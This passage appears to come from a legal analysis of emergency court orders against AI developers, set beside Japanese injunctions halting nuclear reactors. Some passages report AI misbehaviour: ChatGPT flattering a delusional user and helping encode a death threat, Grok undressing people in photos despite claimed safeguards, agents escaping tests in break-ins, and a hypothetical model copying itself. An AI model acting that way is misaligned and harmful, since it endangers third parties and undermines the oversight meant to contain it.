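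The weakness of Johnson's proposal is that a judge cannot work out the probability of a catastrophe from an organisation's bad habits. Almost any ambitious organisation has people who are loyal to the project and impatient with critics. Some of the evidence against CERN is also slight, such as a physicist jokingly threatening an audience with a laser pointer if anyone disagreed. A judge could use the four categories to decide how far to trust a developer's safety report, but not to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in a billion chance. They would probably be most useful for deciding whether to order something modest, such as a review by experts with no stake in the result. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested having one team assess a risky experiment objectively and another argue that it was dangerous. An AI developer could pay for both teams without stopping work.

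### When the halt is dangerous too

If courts weigh a harm by multiplying its size by its probability, a plaintiff can justify any order by alleging a large enough harm. If the loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is infinitely bad, and no harm to the defendant could outweigh it. Johnson worried that courts would become puppets of anyone who objected to a scientific project too complicated for a judge to understand. A court that used this calculation would have stopped the collider, and a lawyer could make the same argument against a new vaccine or a radio telescope by describing a way it might cause a catastrophe.

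Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, makes a related objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that society should avoid an activity until somebody proves it safe. He argues that the strong version of the principle forbids everything, because doing nothing also has risks. He also warns that people who can vividly imagine a terrible outcome tend to stop thinking about how likely it is. A judge who has just read a dozen executives' remarks about human extinction might well do the same.

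In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein supports precautions against catastrophic harm, even if it is improbable or nobody can estimate the odds, as long as the precautions are not too expensive and do not create comparable dangers. If the harm would be irreversible, he thinks it can also be worth paying to keep options open while learning more. Posner was more willing to estimate everything in rough numbers, but he also thought governments gave too little attention to unlikely disasters. Neither position leads directly to court-ordered halts, because an agency or legislature could take the same precautions.

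Sunstein's condition about comparable dangers is especially important for AI. A halt could let a less careful foreign developer take the lead. It could also delay tools for finding software flaws or stopping an epidemic. These dangers belong in H_d in Posner's formula, and they could easily decide the case. Suppose halting one company raised the chance of a $10 trillion disaster somewhere else by 1 in 20,000. This would add $500 million to H_d, twice the limit in the first example, so the judge should refuse the order.

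The developer would have no better evidence for a probability of 1 in 20,000 than the plaintiff had for 1 in 10,000. It seems fair to ignore any catastrophe that either side can support with no more than a story. The carp case shows that courts can apply this standard, since there was evidence of danger from the fish in DNA tests and forty years of observed migration, and evidence of danger from the order in actual floods in Chicago. The AI break-ins of 2026 are similar evidence about the danger from agents that escape from tests, but not about the danger that AI will end the world.

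Sunstein's point about options also gives a plaintiff a reason to ask for a short halt. A pause of a few weeks is much less burdensome than a ban, and it is worthwhile if the judge will learn something in the meantime, for example from outside experts' tests of the model. If no new evidence is expected, the judge will know no more at the end of the pause than at the start.

### When a government asks

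Governments can sometimes avoid much of this argument. When a legislature has forbidden certain conduct and authorised officials to seek an injunction against it, many courts infer that the legislature has already judged the conduct harmful, and do not require the government to prove the harm.

California's version comes from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a government is reasonably likely to win a case of this kind, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the judge must compare the actual harms on both sides. Florida appeals courts have gone further and presumed irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, its general authority to protect public health and safety.

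Federal courts have used similar presumptions, but these look less secure since *Winter* and *Starbucks v. McKinney*, unless a statute clearly calls for a more lenient test. Private plaintiffs such as the San Francisco nonprofits cannot use a presumption reserved for governments.

A presumption of irreparable harm is most useful for the narrower orders. Florida's consumer-protection statute forbids deceptive advertising, so the state has a good argument that it need not prove irreparable harm to stop OpenAI from misdescribing ChatGPT. No statute forbids OpenAI from training its next model, so to stop that, Florida must first persuade the judge that a model nobody has built yet is likely to be a public nuisance. In California, a developer facing a halt could also easily show that the order would do it grave harm, and the judge would then have to weigh that harm against the risk of a catastrophe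 without the presumption's help.

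## How fast restraining orders come and how far they reach

A judge can grant a narrow emergency order within days. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked, three days after his former girlfriend's lawyers applied for the order. An order against a whole model raises problems that hardly came up in that case, such as who pays if the judge is wrong and how to verify that the company obeyed.

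### One account in three days

The woman sued as Jane Doe, and Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) gives her account. Her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT heavily for months and came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and the medical industry was out to get him. ChatGPT told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". It also generated dozens of fake psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. He left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat, which he sent to her and her family.

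OpenAI had already shut his account once, in August 2025, for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It rejected his appeal, then reversed the decision the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. Doe reported him by name that November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. In January 2026 police arrested him on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail. On April 8 a judge ordered his release.

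Doe sued the next day. Her lawyers applied for a temporary restraining order (TRO) on Friday, April 10, and Judge Harold Kahn granted one on Monday. The table compares her five requests with what OpenAI had agreed to beforehand and with the order that Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes.

| Doe's request | OpenAI's position before the hearing | Reported order |
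|---|---|---|
| Cut off the man's access to ChatGPT and other OpenAI products | Agreed to suspend his accounts, pending a full review | Account locked until a hearing on May 6 |
| Make sure he has no new accounts | Agreed to take some steps | None reported |
| Tell Doe if he tries to come back | No commitment | None reported |
| Warn other possible victims and the police | No commitment | None reported |
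| Preserve his chat logs and give them to Doe | Had not agreed to hand them over | Copies to Doe's lawyers by April 17 |

OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, as soon as it heard about the problem, while Doe's lawyers say it agreed to do so on April 9. The account was already suspended when the judge ruled, so the order mainly stopped OpenAI from reopening it, as the company had the previous August, and gave Doe's lawyers evidence that only OpenAI had.

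The application relied mostly on negligence, not public nuisance, and on a California rule that the more harm a plaintiff faces, the less certain the claim has to be. Doe's complaint also seeks changes affecting other users, including safeguards against delusions, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. Her lawyers kept the application narrower and left those requests for later. The May 6 hearing seems to have drawn little press coverage, so it is unclear how long the lock lasted.

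### The man who was not in court

The order restricted somebody who was not a party to the case and had no chance to be heard. Eugene Volokh, a law professor specialising in free speech, objected to this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). OpenAI can close an account without raising a First Amendment problem, but if a judge makes it do so, the government is restricting what the user can write. Volokh asked whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail in the same way. In an earlier post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), he pointed out that Doe's lawyers had not discussed the user's speech.

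OpenAI's lawyers raised the user's rights at the hearing, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media. Volokh's research assistant, who listened to the hearing, reported no discussion of those rights by the judge.

The law in *Packingham* shut thousands of people out of many websites, perhaps for decades, whereas this order kept one man off one company's service for about three weeks. He could still use another chatbot or write his own emails. Volokh conceded that an emergency order of this kind might be justifiable, particularly if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously unwell. The order's narrow scope seems enough to defend a short order, but it would be a weaker defense of a permanent ban, since the criminal court had dismissed the charges without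 a conviction. Inviting him to the May hearing would have dealt with much of the problem.

An order against a whole model would affect the speech of everyone who uses it. Two Supreme Court cases about nuisances suggest how judges might approach this. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the court refused to let a state shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a nuisance. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from closing a bookshop used for prostitution, because the state was targeting the prostitution and not the books. New York's highest court later protected the shop under the state's own constitution. An order aimed at agents that break into computers looks like the bookshop case, while one aimed at what a chatbot tells lonely people is closer to the newspaper case.

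Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, backed the chatbot company's attempt to appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that constitutional protection should not depend on the means of expression. The question was still in dispute in October 2026, when a widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that the First Amendment did not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

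### One feature in five weeks

A Dutch court went further than Judge Kahn and stopped a function of an AI system for a whole country. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let users of the social network X edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok, and people used it to undress strangers in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

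*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly and applied for an emergency ruling on February 19, 2026. xAI and X replied that they had added strict safeguards in January. On March 9, their lawyers wrote that Grok did not permit sexual images of real people without their consent. The same day, Offlimits got Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing.

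That video largely decided the case. On March 26, Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards were effective, while Offlimits had given reasonable grounds for doubt. The judge also noted that the companies were inconsistent in claiming that Grok could not produce child abuse images while arguing that nobody could guarantee 100 percent compliance.

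*The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) lists the terms of the order. The companies may not use Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, or make or distribute child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok violates these terms. The companies must also tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied. The penalty is €100,000 a day, with a cap of €10 million that would be reached after 100 days. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026), the cap applies separately to each of the three companies, so together they could owe up to €30 million.

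Offlimits and its lawyers think the ban is worldwide in practice. Offlimits (2026) reasons that Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, so the only way to protect every Dutch resident is to switch the function off everywhere. The court's summary in *Vonnis in kort geding* (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) mentions only people living in the Netherlands and images made or distributed there. Both can be right, because a legally narrow order can have a very broad effect if the company cannot tell whom the order protects.

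An American plaintiff could not simply copy this case, because Dutch law let Offlimits sue in the public interest without naming its supporters, and European privacy law gave it a claim based on the use of someone's face. But its method of showing the judge a video made three days before the hearing would work anywhere, because a judge can understand such a video without hiring an expert.

### Quick refusals and a trademark

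Courts can also rule quickly on requests for broader orders, but they usually refuse them. On March 4, 2026, Seth Brunell asked a Vermont court to stop OpenAI from altering its AI model. He believed the software contained four entities that would be harmed or lost in the update. Judge Daniel Richardson signed a refusal that evening, and the court filed it the next day.

Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026) gives several reasons. Brunell could not sue on behalf of someone or something else, and he skipped "several ontological and legal steps" in assuming that the four were beings with rights. His own lost income was a financial loss, so it was not irreparable. The judge added that OpenAI had to at least have a chance to reply, and offered to schedule a hearing once Brunell had formally served the company with the lawsuit. The need to give the company a chance to reply would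 apply equally to a better claim about a model.

Rebecca Trinidad accused OpenAI of infringing her copyright and taking trade secrets, and asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to order the company to "cease and desist all infringing deployment". A judge refused 13 days later, according to the court.

A trademark case went much better for the plaintiff. IYO, a start-up that makes wearable technology, sued in June 2025 to stop OpenAI from using the name "io" for AI devices. Judge Trina Thompson granted a TRO within two weeks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports that she replaced it with a preliminary injunction on April 23, 2026. OpenAI had to stop using the name but could keep designing the device.

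| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to stop | Time from request to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brunell v. OpenAI* (2026) | Changes to OpenAI's model | Same day | Refused |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* (2026) | One user's access | 3 days | Account locked |
| *IYO v. IO Products* (2025) | Use of the name "io" | 11 days | Name barred |
| *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2025) | "All infringing deployment" | 13 days | Refused |
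| Offlimits' case against xAI and X (2026) | Undressing images and child abuse images | 35 days | Barred for the Netherlands |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* (2025) | OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, among other things | 95 days | Refused |
| *Florida v. OpenAI* (2026) | New models without independent guardrails, among other things | About seven weeks without a ruling by mid-November | Pending |

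Seven cases are too few to prove much, and several of the failed claims would have lost regardless of the remedy requested. Still, all three successful plaintiffs could point to something specific, and OpenAI or xAI could comply with the order without withdrawing a model.

### Evidence in a hurry

Doe's lawyers emailed OpenAI about the application before 10 a.m. on April 9, so the company had four days to prepare. That was enough time because the argument concerned one account and needed only two sworn statements and some screenshots.

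Even so, some of the evidence was less clear than it looked. The application cites a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent plans. Volokh read the exhibits and guessed that the title referred to the man's theory that a pregnant woman's sleep apnea deprives her baby of oxygen. Nobody at the hearing knew what it meant. If the application misread the title, the mistake probably made no difference, because there was plenty of other evidence of danger.

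A misreading of an AI developer's safety test could matter far more. Suppose a plaintiff shows that a model tried to copy itself to another computer in 12 out of 100 trials. The developer might reply that its researchers had instructed the model to try, or had since fixed the problem. A judge would need the test instructions, the logs and someone independent to explain them. Doe's lawyers asked for faster access to OpenAI's documents to prepare for the next hearing, and a plaintiff who wants to halt a model should probably ask for the same access first. The judge could grant that request within days, even if the halt had to wait.

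### Who pays if the order was wrong

Doe asked the judge to waive the bond, the security that a plaintiff normally has to post, because closing one account costs OpenAI nothing.

Stopping a model could be very expensive. If it cost a developer $10 million a day, a bond covering 60 days would have to be $600 million, far more than the San Francisco nonprofits could raise. Bond companies charge only a small fraction of the total, but they want collateral. Federal judges have often required only a token sum from groups suing in the public interest, and California lets judges excuse plaintiffs who cannot afford a bond. But a small bond leaves the developer at risk of losses it can't recover, because a defendant can usually recover no more than the amount of the bond for a wrongful injunction.

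Attorneys general have another advantage because California exempts public bodies from posting a bond and Florida's rules let a judge excuse the state. If Florida won its injunction without a bond and then lost at trial, OpenAI would probably have to bear the whole cost of the delay, so a judge may want stronger evidence before granting the injunction.

### What exactly the company must not do

A ban on "new AI models" would be much harder to interpret than an order to lock an account or drop the name "io". If OpenAI fixed a bug, retrained an existing model on recent news, or joined two old models together, its lawyers and Florida's could disagree about whether the result counted as new. A judge could instead forbid training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, such as 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 applies to a model. That limit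 would be clear, but a developer could still make a more dangerous model without exceeding it by using computing more efficiently.

A restraining order needs clear wording because a court cannot properly punish a company for breaking an ambiguous one. The Supreme Court held in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that civil contempt is inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct.

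The plaintiff also has to prove the breach, which was difficult even in a dispute over a two-letter name. IYO accused OpenAI of breaking the TRO with a post on its website, but Judge Thompson found that IYO had not shown a violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Sanctions for Website Post in 'io' Trademark Suit* (2025). That post was public, but training takes place inside data centres, and an outsider cannot tell from the electricity bill whether a company is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. A court would need an inspector with access to the computers, or sworn reports from the engineers who run them. The Dutch court relied on written confirmation and daily fines, which suits a product that Offlimits can test from its own office but would not suit a model that only employees can use.

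An order can still affect a whole service if the instruction is simple. In a copyright case in May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs, including conversations that users wanted deleted. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that OpenAI failed to get the order reconsidered. The order affected the privacy of a vast number of people who were not in court, but OpenAI knew what it had to keep and could go on running ChatGPT.

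### Orders suspended during an appeal

A company that loses a preliminary injunction can appeal at once and ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. Federal judges weigh much the same factors as for the injunction, except that the company now has to show that it is likely to win. A party usually cannot appeal a TRO, but courts may allow it when the order lasts long enough to work like a preliminary injunction. In the "io" case, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the TRO in December 2025, almost six months after Thompson granted it.

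Under an unusual California rule, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to do something new, but not one that only forbids conduct and keeps things as they are. The state's supreme court explained the distinction in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021). An order not to train the next model would probably stay in force during the appeal. An order to recall a model from the public, or to build new safeguards into it, might be suspended as soon as the developer appealed. The nonprofits in the San Francisco case therefore have a reason to ask for a ban rather than a list of improvements, even though a list would be easier to justify.

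A stay, which suspends the order during an appeal, can decide the dispute. If the appeal takes six months, a developer that gets a stay may finish training the model before the judges rule, and one that doesn't loses six months even if it wins.

### A company in another state

A court also needs power over the company. In 2025, Sumi Kim sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and six other defendants in a federal court in Virginia, saying they had intruded on and misused a system called ResonanceOS, and asked for a TRO. OpenAI (2025) replied that the Virginia court had no jurisdiction over it. A company can face any kind of lawsuit where it is "at home", which for OpenAI means Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In any other state, the lawsuit has to arise from or relate to something the company did there, and OpenAI said Kim had alleged no such connection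 to Virginia.

OpenAI had other good answers, such as that Kim's supposed copyright registration number was only the case number of an application. The lawyers were still arguing over whether the court should dismiss the case in October, when X Corp. (2025) filed its last reply.

The jurisdiction argument would be much weaker against Florida. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), which OpenAI cited against Kim, the Supreme Court let courts in two states hear cases about car crashes there because Ford sold so many cars in those states. OpenAI would struggle to deny that Florida courts may hear a case about harm to its users in Florida, but it might argue that training a model in another state is unrelated to those users.

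A San Francisco judge has a simpler task, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California. A court with power over a company can order it to stop doing something elsewhere, so it would not matter much if the computers were in Texas.

### One state's rules for everyone

Even with jurisdiction over OpenAI, a Florida judge might not be able to control what the company does in California. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place. OpenAI could argue that California's legislature has considered the risks of advanced AI and chosen to require reports and safety plans rather than ban training.

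Florida's best answer is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it changes how people do business elsewhere. But California was regulating sales within the state. The equivalent for Florida would be to keep a dangerous new model away from Floridians, and a ban on training it anywhere goes well beyond that.

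Tamlyn Hunt avoided this problem by seeking an order that applied only in Hawaii. A statewide order works reasonably well for a chatbot, because a company can block most of a state's internet addresses. It does not work for training, because a model trained for users in Texas can also break into a computer in Florida.

### *Trump v. CASA*

Federal courts also face a limit on whom their orders can protect. Federal judges had issued nationwide orders blocking President Trump's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A federal judge may give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have standing, but may not extend the order simply to protect everyone else.

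This would matter a lot to someone like Doe in federal court. If one user complains that ChatGPT is dangerous, the judge can protect that user without changing the product for millions of others. Hugging Face could get an order to keep OpenAI's agents off its own servers, but other companies would have to sue separately or join a class action.

But the decision may not rule out a halt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion gives the example of a neighbour who plays loud music all night. A judge can protect the person who sued only by making the neighbour turn it down, which also benefits everyone else on the street. Training a model is somewhat similar, because a company cannot stop training it for one plaintiff and continue for everyone else. The plaintiff would first have to show that no narrower order would work. If a firewall around Hugging Face's servers would keep the agents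 out, the firewall is complete relief. Plaintiffs are not entitled even to that, because the Supreme Court described complete relief as the most a judge may grant.

*CASA* interprets a federal statute, so it does not bind state judges. Florida, the eight other states and the nonprofits sued in state courts, where OpenAI and the other developers can cite the decision only as persuasive authority.

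### When the company has already stopped

Companies often respond to a request for an emergency order by stopping voluntarily. OpenAI had given up the "io" name by early 2026 and asked to postpone the hearing on a longer injunction. Judge Thompson refused in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning 'Io' Name* (2026). At the April hearing, she asked why OpenAI had tried to delay it until January 2027, about a month before the company might start selling the devices. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's 'io' Move Is 'Red Flag' in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026) reports that she doubted OpenAI's promise to stop using the name. She granted the injunction nine days after the hearing.

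A defendant who stops the challenged conduct after being sued usually does not end the case, but the court may still refuse an injunction. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the government sued over a banker who sat on the boards of competing companies, and he then resigned. The Supreme Court held that his resignation did not end the case, but it upheld the refusal of an injunction because the government had not shown enough danger that he would do it again. Judges are supposed to consider whether the promise to stop is sincere, how effectively the defendant has stopped, and what the defendant did before.

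By that standard, Doe had a strong argument, because OpenAI had suspended the account only while it reviewed the matter and had already restored the same man's access once. xAI's safeguards were ineffective, since Grok was still generating images that undressed people.

OpenAI's pause in training is harder to assess. It seems sincere enough, but it is temporary, and it followed a series of break-ins.

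An order requiring OpenAI to give the court and the state 30 days' notice before it resumes training would be a sensible compromise. It would cost the company very little, so there would be no dispute over a huge bond, and it would give Florida time to ask for a halt with evidence about the actual model. OpenAI could still object that a notice period helps its rivals, which could keep training without giving notice.

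## Japanese court orders stopping nuclear reactors after Fukushima

No American judge has yet ordered an AI developer to stop training a model. Japanese judges have ruled many times on comparable requests about nuclear reactors since March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima No. 1 plant. People living near other plants asked courts to keep the reactors there switched off because of the risk of earthquakes or volcanic eruptions. Courts issued four emergency orders to stop reactors, and later decisions lifted all four.

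Before the accident, the ministry that promoted nuclear power also regulated its safety. In 2012, the government abolished the ministry's safety agency and set up a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) (Kanehira, 2020, *The Transformation of Nuclear Lawsuits after the Fukushima Accident and the Future of Nuclear Power*). No reactor could restart until the NRA had approved it under new, stricter standards. Japanese judges therefore had to decide how far to trust a new regulator whose predecessor had failed.

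### The claim and the procedure

Residents usually sue the power company, not the government. They rely on personal rights, which Japanese courts trace to the constitution's protection of life and well-being. These rights work somewhat like property rights, in that a person can go to court to stop a threat to their life or health before any harm occurs. But the plaintiff has to show a "concrete danger", which means more than the general risk of nuclear power.

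Japanese plaintiffs face no barrier like the American special-injury rule. In a 2014 case about the Oi plant, judges in Fukui reasoned that the need for an injunction is greater when the same conduct threatens many people's rights at once. A later Fukui order protected applicants who lived up to 250 kilometres from the reactors (*Application for a Provisional Disposition to Halt Oi Units 3 and 4 and Takahama Units 3 and 4*, published on the judiciary's website, Courts in Japan).

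Residents can bring an ordinary lawsuit, apply for a provisional disposition, or do both. Kikuchi compares the two in a University of Tokyo doctoral thesis, *A Joint-Thinking Method for Technical Disputes about Nuclear Power and the Role of Engineering in Nuclear Trials*. An ordinary lawsuit normally takes two or three years to reach a first judgment, which does not bind the company during an appeal. A provisional disposition, issued under the Civil Provisional Remedies Act, takes about a year and requires only a preliminary showing instead of full proof. It binds the company immediately, even if the company objects or appeals, but a final judgment in an ordinary lawsuit on the same question overrides it.

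According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), a trade body, the company can ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime, but only to prevent damage that could not be compensated. In effect, the company has to prove irreparable harm.

Even this fast procedure took months, whereas the San Francisco judge had OpenAI lock a man's account within three days. The first order against the Takahama plant came a little over four months after the application, and the second took more than 13 months. The first order against the Ikata plant took 21 months, because the residents lost in the lower court and had to appeal.

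### Who has to show that a reactor is safe

In 1973, residents near Ikata, on the island of Shikoku, sued to cancel the government's permit for the plant's first reactor. They lost at every level, but the reasoning in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992) has helped plaintiffs since. Under that reasoning, judges should ask whether the government's safety criteria were unreasonable in light of current science and whether its experts made serious errors or omissions in applying them, rather than decide for themselves whether a reactor was safe.

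Normally, the plaintiffs would have had to prove such a flaw. But the government held all the safety documents, so the court required it to first show, with evidence, that neither the criteria nor the review was unreasonable. If it failed, the judge would presume a flaw. Kanehira traces the rule to an earlier appeal in the same case, in which the government had repeatedly refused to hand over its documents.

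That lawsuit was against the government. In 1994 a court in Sendai adapted the rule to a suit against the company that ran the Onagawa plant, and divided the burden into three steps:

1. The residents show that an accident could harm them.
2. The company shows, using unpublished documents if necessary, that it has adequate grounds for considering the reactor safe. If it cannot, the court presumes that the reactor is unsafe.
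3. If the company succeeds, the residents have to prove the danger themselves.

Since Fukushima, most courts have let a company complete the second step by showing that neither the NRA's standards nor its finding that the reactor met them was unreasonable. Kanehira reports criticism of this approach by two scholars. Sakurai thinks the company's burden is light in practice because the NRA's approval is almost enough to meet it. Kurokawa finds it odd that a company should have to defend rules that the government imposed on it. Judges who agreed on the three steps still reached opposite results, mostly because they disagreed about how much a company must show beyond its licence.

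### The four orders

| Reactors | Order | Main reason | Lifted by | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 3 and 4 | Fukui District Court, April 14, 2015 | The NRA's standards were too lax | Same court, December 24, 2015 | 8 months |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | Otsu District Court, March 9, 2016 | The company had not shown enough about accidents and earthquakes | Osaka High Court, March 28, 2017 | 12½ months |
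| Ikata 3 | Hiroshima High Court, December 13, 2017 | A possible eruption of Mount Aso | Same court, September 25, 2018 | 9 months |
| Ikata 3 | Hiroshima High Court, January 17, 2020 | A possible active fault, and Mount Aso | Same court, March 18, 2021 | 14 months |

The Fukui judges who issued the first order thought the NRA's standards were so lenient that a reactor could meet them and still be dangerous. Eight days later, a court in Kagoshima refused to stop the Sendai plant. According to Kyushu Electric's *Summary of the Decision on the Provisional Disposition to Halt the Sendai Nuclear Power Station*, the Kagoshima judges found nothing unreasonable in the same standards, because specialists had developed them over many meetings using the latest research.

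In December 2015, the Fukui court lifted its own order under a different presiding judge. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom's *Statement Protesting the Fukui District Court's Cancellation of the Takahama Order* quotes the new decision at length. The judges promised a strict review and agreed to presume danger if the company failed to make its case. But they asked only whether the company had reduced the risk to a level society can ignore, and they decided that it had.

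Twenty-nine residents of neighbouring Shiga Prefecture applied for the Otsu order. Takahama 3 had restarted in January 2016. Takahama 4 followed on February 26 but shut down automatically three days later, according to World Nuclear News' *High court lifts Takahama injunction*. The owner, Kansai Electric, switched off Takahama 3 the day after the order. The order was the first from a Japanese court to stop a reactor that had restarted since Fukushima.

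The Otsu judges wanted Kansai Electric to explain how the rules had changed because of Fukushima and what it had done in response, and they did not accept the permit as a sufficient answer. They said they were not taking over the NRA's job. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom quotes the judges' view that disasters had repeatedly exceeded expectations, so regulators should assume they have overlooked something and leave an ample margin. The same court upheld the order that July. The Osaka High Court then lifted it, reasoning that a reactor meeting the NRA's standards is, in principle, safe enough.

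The first Ikata order is perhaps the most relevant to rare catastrophes. Takigawa (2018), in *Report from Shikoku Electric*, confirms that the Hiroshima judges accepted the NRA's work on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and objected only to its treatment of volcanoes. Under the NRA's own guide, a site is unsuitable unless there is a sufficiently small chance that an eruption too violent to design against will affect the plant during its lifetime. Mount Aso, about 130 kilometres away, had such an eruption some 90,000 years ago. The judges found the site unsuitable because they thought volcanologists could not rule out another within the reactor's roughly 40 years of operation, and they saw no proof that the flows of hot gas and ash had missed the site last time.

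If eruptions on that scale occurred about once every 90,000 years, the chance of one occurring within a 40-year period would be about 1 in 2,250, although a single past eruption is a poor basis for an estimate. Such an eruption would also devastate much of the region whether or not the reactor was running. The order was due to expire on September 30, 2018, but the same court lifted it five days early.

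In the second Ikata case, the judges thought that Shikoku Electric had not properly checked for an active fault within two kilometres of the plant, and that the NRA had been wrong to accept the company's application. They also thought the company's estimate of an Aso eruption was too low, according to World Nuclear News' *Second injunction keeps Ikata reactor offline*. The reactor was already off for an inspection, as it had been when the court issued the first order.

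The four orders covered only three reactors, and only Takahama 3 was running when a judge ordered it to stop. When a court refused to stop the Mihama 3 reactor, Jiji Press (2022) noted that Takahama was still the only working plant that a Japanese court had halted.

### Judgments that did not stop a reactor

Residents have also won ordinary lawsuits, but those judgments had much less immediate effect. In *Claim for an Injunction against Operating Oi Units 3 and 4* (2014), the Fukui District Court barred Kansai Electric from running two reactors at Oi. The judgment did not bind the company while it appealed, and the company restarted both reactors in spring 2018. That July, an appeal court overturned the judgment, reasoning that legislators should decide whether to accept the risks inherent in nuclear power.

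In March 2021, a court in Mito ruled against restarting the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant, which had been off since the 2011 earthquake. WTOP's *Japan court denies nuke plant restart over evacuation plan* (2021) reports that Judge Eiko Maeda considered the plant adequately protected against earthquakes but found serious problems with the evacuation plans. More than 900,000 people live within 30 kilometres of the plant. The ruling had no immediate effect, and the owner said it would appeal.

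A third judgment took more than ten years. Residents sued over the Tomari plant in Hokkaido in November 2011, and about 1,200 people had joined by the time the court ruled in May 2022, according to Sugasawa (2023), in *Studies of Public Law Cases*. The court ordered the company to keep the three reactors off because the plant lacked a sea wall that the regulations required, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, but it refused to order the company to dismantle them. The NRA had not approved the reactors either, so the court was not overruling it.

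Residents can also sue the government to cancel an approval. In December 2020, the Osaka District Court cancelled the NRA's approval of Oi 3 and 4, but the reactors could keep running because the plaintiffs had not sought a provisional disposition, as World Nuclear News' *Japanese court rejects safety approval of Ohi units* explains. The case depended on one clause in the NRA's review guidelines. Estimates of how hard the ground might shake use averages from past earthquakes, and the clause told reviewers to consider that real earthquakes vary around those averages. In May 2026, the Osaka High Court reversed the decision. Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors* (2026) reports that the court did not read the clause as requiring the NRA to consider adding a margin to the average, and thought Kansai Electric's cautious assumptions already allowed for the variation.

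### How often residents lose

There seems to be no official count of these cases. Kikuchi lists 30 that residents filed between the accident and the end of 2016, nine of them marked as applications for provisional dispositions. In the decisions that Kanehira, Jiji Press and the courts describe, residents won four applications for provisional dispositions and lost at least eight. The courts refused applications over the Sendai and Genkai plants and some of those over Ikata. They also refused one in which residents tried to stop seven Kansai Electric reactors because COVID-19 would make it harder to evacuate, according to the decision on the Courts in Japan website.

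Plaintiffs have done particularly badly since 2024. The main rulings were:

- **2024:** In March the Osaka High Court refused to stop Mihama 3, the Fukui District Court refused to stop Mihama 3 and Takahama 1 to 4, and a court in Oita rejected a claim over Ikata 3.
- **2025:** Courts in Hiroshima and Matsuyama rejected claims over Ikata 3 in March. In November an appeal court in Kanazawa upheld the Fukui refusals.
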